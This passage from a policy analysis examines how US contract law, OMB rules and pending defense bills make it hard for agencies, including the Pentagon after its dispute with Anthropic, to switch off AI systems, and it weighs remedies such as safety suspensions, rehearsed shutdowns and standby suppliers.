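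The table answers four questions about each claim, assuming an American civilian agency with a fixed-price commercial contract.

| Question | The work | The supplier | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts? | The agency must still do it | The supplier loses the work when the contract ends | It keeps running until the contract ends |
| Who must justify a decision? | Officials who let the work lapse | The officer who wants to extend without competition | Usually nobody, whether it stays on or goes off |
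| Who pays? | The agency | The agency, for closing costs and a replacement | The agency, for the unused model and the staff who do its work |
| Who is likely to get the blame? | Managers who miss deadlines | The contracting officer, if service stops | The manager who turned it off |

The rules clearly favour continuing the work. A benefits office has to decide claims whether or not it has a supplier, and FEMA's directives tell agencies to resume essential functions within 12 hours. This continuity benefits claimants. The office can comply with the model switched off if it has enough caseworkers to read the files.

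The rules favour the incumbent supplier more as a contract nears its end. A year before then, the supplier has few legal advantages, because the government can decline the next option or terminate without proving fault. In the last month, the supplier may be the only company that can deliver the next day, so a contracting officer who cites urgency will probably pay it to continue.

The rules rarely require an agency to leave a model on, but they make turning it off expensive. If the benefits office turned its model off, it would still owe the monthly fee and would also have to pay for overtime. The manager who made the decision would have to explain the slower service. If the office left a faulty model on, the harm would fall on individual claimants, who might never learn that the summary of their file was wrong. A cautious manager therefore probably has more to fear from turning the model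 off than from leaving it on.

### Lenient treatment of systems already in use

*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) makes the clearest case that the rules protect running systems. OMB's December 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI tells agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok calls this a "massive loophole" because most large developers already had government contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had warned OMB that xAI's Grok broke the neutrality rule, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use. Hickok also objects that users' complaints mostly go to the vendor, so the agency that could stop the model may not hear about them.

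OMB's wording has a practical reason, which is that the government can change a commercial contract only with the supplier's agreement. But an agency can threaten to leave if the supplier refuses. It would lose very little money by leaving xAI, which agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. An agency that stays in such a contract is probably worried about replacing the model rather than about the cost of terminating.

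Other new rules, including GSA's AI clause and the EU's AI Act, also spare systems already in use. A similar provision appears in the May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, part of the annual defense policy bill. The bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force. Under a provision headed "Continuity of operations", the Pentagon would not have to suspend or terminate anything in the meantime.

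Without that provision, someone could argue that the Pentagon had to pause every targeting tool while officials rewrote a directive. The provision leaves the Defense Secretary free to suspend a system, but an existing system stays in use unless someone decides otherwise, whatever the new policy will eventually require.

The Pentagon also has much more time to check models than to adopt them. The House text aims to make new models available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release, with security testing as part of the process. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems under a standard framework that Congress required in the 2026 defense law, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A model that replaced Claude in September 2026 could therefore run for more than a year before that assessment was due. The law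 also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful model that only a few people use.

Basumallik and colleagues quote Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy favours adopting AI in general, but Hegseth still banned Claude a few weeks later.

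### The government's freedom to stop

The opposing argument is that officials already have more power than they need to stop using an AI system. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI vendor, and *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports a ruling that let it exclude one too. CISA can have a product disconnected within days, and a contracting officer can end a commercial contract with one notice. The officer has to justify a bridge contract, but not a decision to let a contract expire.

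These powers are good evidence against the claim that the law protects suppliers. Suppliers usually can't leave a contract, which keeps systems running but protects the agency. Hickok's complaint that nobody has to use the powers still stands, since an agency can leave a bad model running for years even if it could terminate the contract at any time. For civilian agencies, the main exception to this discretion is OMB's rule on high-impact AI.

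### Technical dependence and poor planning

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, attribute the military's dependence on technology companies to outsourcing rather than to the termination rules or the exemptions. In their account, the government began outsourcing much more of its technology development in the late 1970s and lost the ability to build and maintain systems itself. It expected competition among companies to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but the defense industry consolidated after the Cold War and costs did not fall. The military mostly rents access to AI, so it has limited control over the models and data it relies on.

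Google was the main partner on the Pentagon's Project Maven until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over Google's contract. The Pentagon therefore knew years before its dispute with Anthropic that a supplier could withdraw. Palantir now owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

The removal of Claude also suggests that an agency's dependence on an AI system affects how long it keeps running more than the law does. The Pentagon took months longer to remove Claude than the Office of Personnel Management did, although it had the same power to terminate for convenience and broader powers to exclude. Its longer phase-out period explains some of the difference, but not why it missed its own deadline.

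But the law also affects how dependent an agency becomes. Agencies become dependent partly because the standard contract doesn't require the supplier to help with a handover, and because officers may buy a model without arranging a fallback. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that stronger rights to data and software would give agencies "more wiggle room to break a contract" with a vendor that performs badly or raises safety concerns. The law may therefore have most of its effect when an agency signs a contract, rather than when it wants to stop using the system.

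Emil Michael's answer to dependence is to use several suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Toh and Mullins doubt that the military has freed itself from Anthropic's technology, let alone from the industry. If the Pentagon had a dispute with Palantir, a choice of models would help much less, because Palantir owns the platform that connects the models to the military's data.

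They want the government to build and run more of its own AI infrastructure, starting with the data systems. They accept that this will cost more at first and be less efficient, and they would still buy commercial technology where it makes sense. Their plan would make future exits easier. But it would take years, so it wouldn't help an agency that had to replace a model this spring. Michael's approach would help sooner if the models are interchangeable in practice.

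### When stopping does harm

An abrupt stop can hurt the people an agency serves. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses a model to flag dangerous drug combinations. If an administrator turns it off during a night shift, a nurse who relies on it may miss one. At a benefits office, a claimant with no money for food could wait longer than five days. During the war with Iran, analysts who suddenly lost Claude would have had to sort through the same intelligence reports with less help, and soldiers could have died because nobody read a report in time.

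This is a good reason for a short delay while the hospital brings in a second pharmacist or the office calls its translator. It becomes weaker with each month the agency could have used to arrange an alternative. A faulty model also harms patients, claimants and soldiers, so an agency has to compare the harm from keeping it running with the harm from stopping it.

The comparison depends on why the agency wants to stop. If the benefits office is leaving because of a dispute over contract terms, the model will be as accurate on day 200 as on day 1, so keeping it until the replacement is ready causes no extra wrong decisions.

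Suppose instead that the model leaves medical conditions out of some summaries, causing caseworkers to wrongly refuse one claim in 200. The office decides about 400,000 claims in 200 days, so 2,000 people would lose benefits they were entitled to. Turning the model off and putting caseworkers on overtime would prevent these refusals, but about 108,000 claims would be waiting when the replacement arrived. That is 54 waiting claims for each wrong refusal avoided, which seems worth it if the office still meets its deadlines. If the fault caused one wrong refusal in 20,000 claims, turning the model off would prevent only 20, or one for every 5,400 waiting claims. The office would then probably do better to keep the model and have caseworkers check its summaries more carefully.

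Caseworkers make mistakes too, so the office should count only the errors that the model adds. The office also may not know the error rate when it has to decide. Staff who spent a day checking a few hundred summaries by hand would find a fault that affects one claim in 200, but probably not one that affects one in 20,000.

Claude was removed mostly because of a dispute, so the long phase-out probably did little harm to safety. The same arrangement would be much worse for a dangerous model, because the Pentagon's reported conditions for an exemption did not include a level of danger above which an office had to stop using the model.

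Officials and suppliers can also describe a dispute over terms as a safety problem to get their way. A useful check is whether the concern would remain if the two sides settled the dispute, as it would if a model were leaking medical records.

### Proposed remedies and pending bills

Many of the current American proposals are in the 2027 defense authorization bill. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's, so the final wording could differ from both. The provisions described here are for the Pentagon and would not directly help the benefits office.

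#### A safety suspension separate from termination

Hickok proposes that agencies suspend contracts that break OMB's rules until the vendor complies, and cancel them if it can't. A suspension is easier to order than a termination because the agency can reverse it. Suspension also lets the agency act on early evidence, before it can prove a breach.

The House subcommittee text comes close to a safety suspension. Staff would have to report promptly if an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. An official would then decide whether the response should be local, program-level or department-wide. For department-wide incidents, the Pentagon would need a plan to correct the problem and proof that it had carried out the plan's safety measures "before continued operational use".

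That last condition resembles CISA's rules for turning Orion back on, but it has two weaknesses. A dangerous fault in one targeting tool might count as a program-level incident, for which restrictions on use would be optional. And the Pentagon would have to confirm only the safety measures, "if any", in the plan, so it would have nothing to confirm if the plan had none. Congress could fix both by requiring a pause after any incident that could kill or seriously injure someone, until an official who doesn't run the system approves its return.

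The text would also bar the Pentagon from penalising contractors, or subcontractors at any level, solely for reporting a fault in good faith. This would partly address the worry that suppliers who may have to pay for faults will avoid looking for them.

A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand focuses on what suppliers must tell the Pentagon. Vincent reports that companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report a material weakness or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material. These reports could give the Pentagon the evidence to suspend a model, but a week is a long time to wait if the model is used to help choose targets.

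#### Rehearsed shutdowns

A rehearsal would cost little. If the benefits office worked without its model for one day, it would decide about 670 fewer claims than usual. Clearing them later, with the model back on, would take about 670 hours of overtime and cost roughly $50,000.

In a one-day test without the model, staff may work harder because they know it is coming back, so a week-long test in one team would be more realistic. The Pentagon could not safely run such a test during an operation, but it could do so in exercises. The Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section headed "Assessment of artificial intelligence effects on warfighter skill retention and operational readiness", and such exercises could provide evidence on that subject.

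#### A standby supplier

Suppose keeping a second model authorised and tested would cost the benefits office $600,000 a year. If the office lost its main model without notice, having the second one would save about $2.9 million in overtime. The arrangement would pay for itself if the office expected a sudden loss about once every five years, or even if losses were rarer, once it counted the harm to claimants from slower decisions. It would not be worth the money for an office that uses AI only to tidy its notes.

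The government already wants the Pentagon to use several suppliers. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing rules so that it could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". The Senate committee's bill would go further by requiring a competitive process for buying AI and cloud services, giving priority to technology that works with several vendors, and promoting interoperability, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA*. The 2026 defense law took a milder measure from the same proposal, a report on competition among AI and cloud companies (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

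The House's 30-day target could shorten the wait for an agency that has no standby. A civilian office that lost its model on 27 February could replace it by 17 June instead of 15 September if authorisation took 30 days instead of 120 and testing still took 80 days. But the target covers only platforms that many parts of the Pentagon share. A model built into a single weapon system could take as long to replace as before.

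If both models run on the same cloud service, an outage there could disable both, so an agency should check the host as well as the developer, the reseller and the contract terms.

#### Exemptions that expire and become public

Congress already has a model for this remedy in its rules on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon waives its policy on these weapons, it must notify the defense committees within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the system and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon can extend a waiver beyond that duration without telling the committees. They propose requiring a new notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

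If the same rule had covered exemptions from the Claude ban, Congress would have learned of any exemption within a month of the Pentagon granting it. The main text of such a notice is unclassified, so the Pentagon could usually publish it as well as send it to Congress, and use the annex for details that would help an enemy, such as which unit had no backup.

Warren's original bill with Senator Eric Schmitt similarly allowed national security exemptions from its rules on the use of government data. The Pentagon could grant them if it gave notice, and the yearly reports to Congress on AI competition would list them, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*.

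An expiry date alone may achieve little. If an exemption runs out and the office still has no alternative, the official who granted it will be under pressure to renew it, much as officials kept approving new bridge contracts. Each renewal should therefore require evidence of progress, such as a second model in testing or a completed rehearsal, and approval from a more senior official than the last. An exemption for a dangerous model should last days instead of months, only long enough to bring in the extra staff needed for a safe shutdown.
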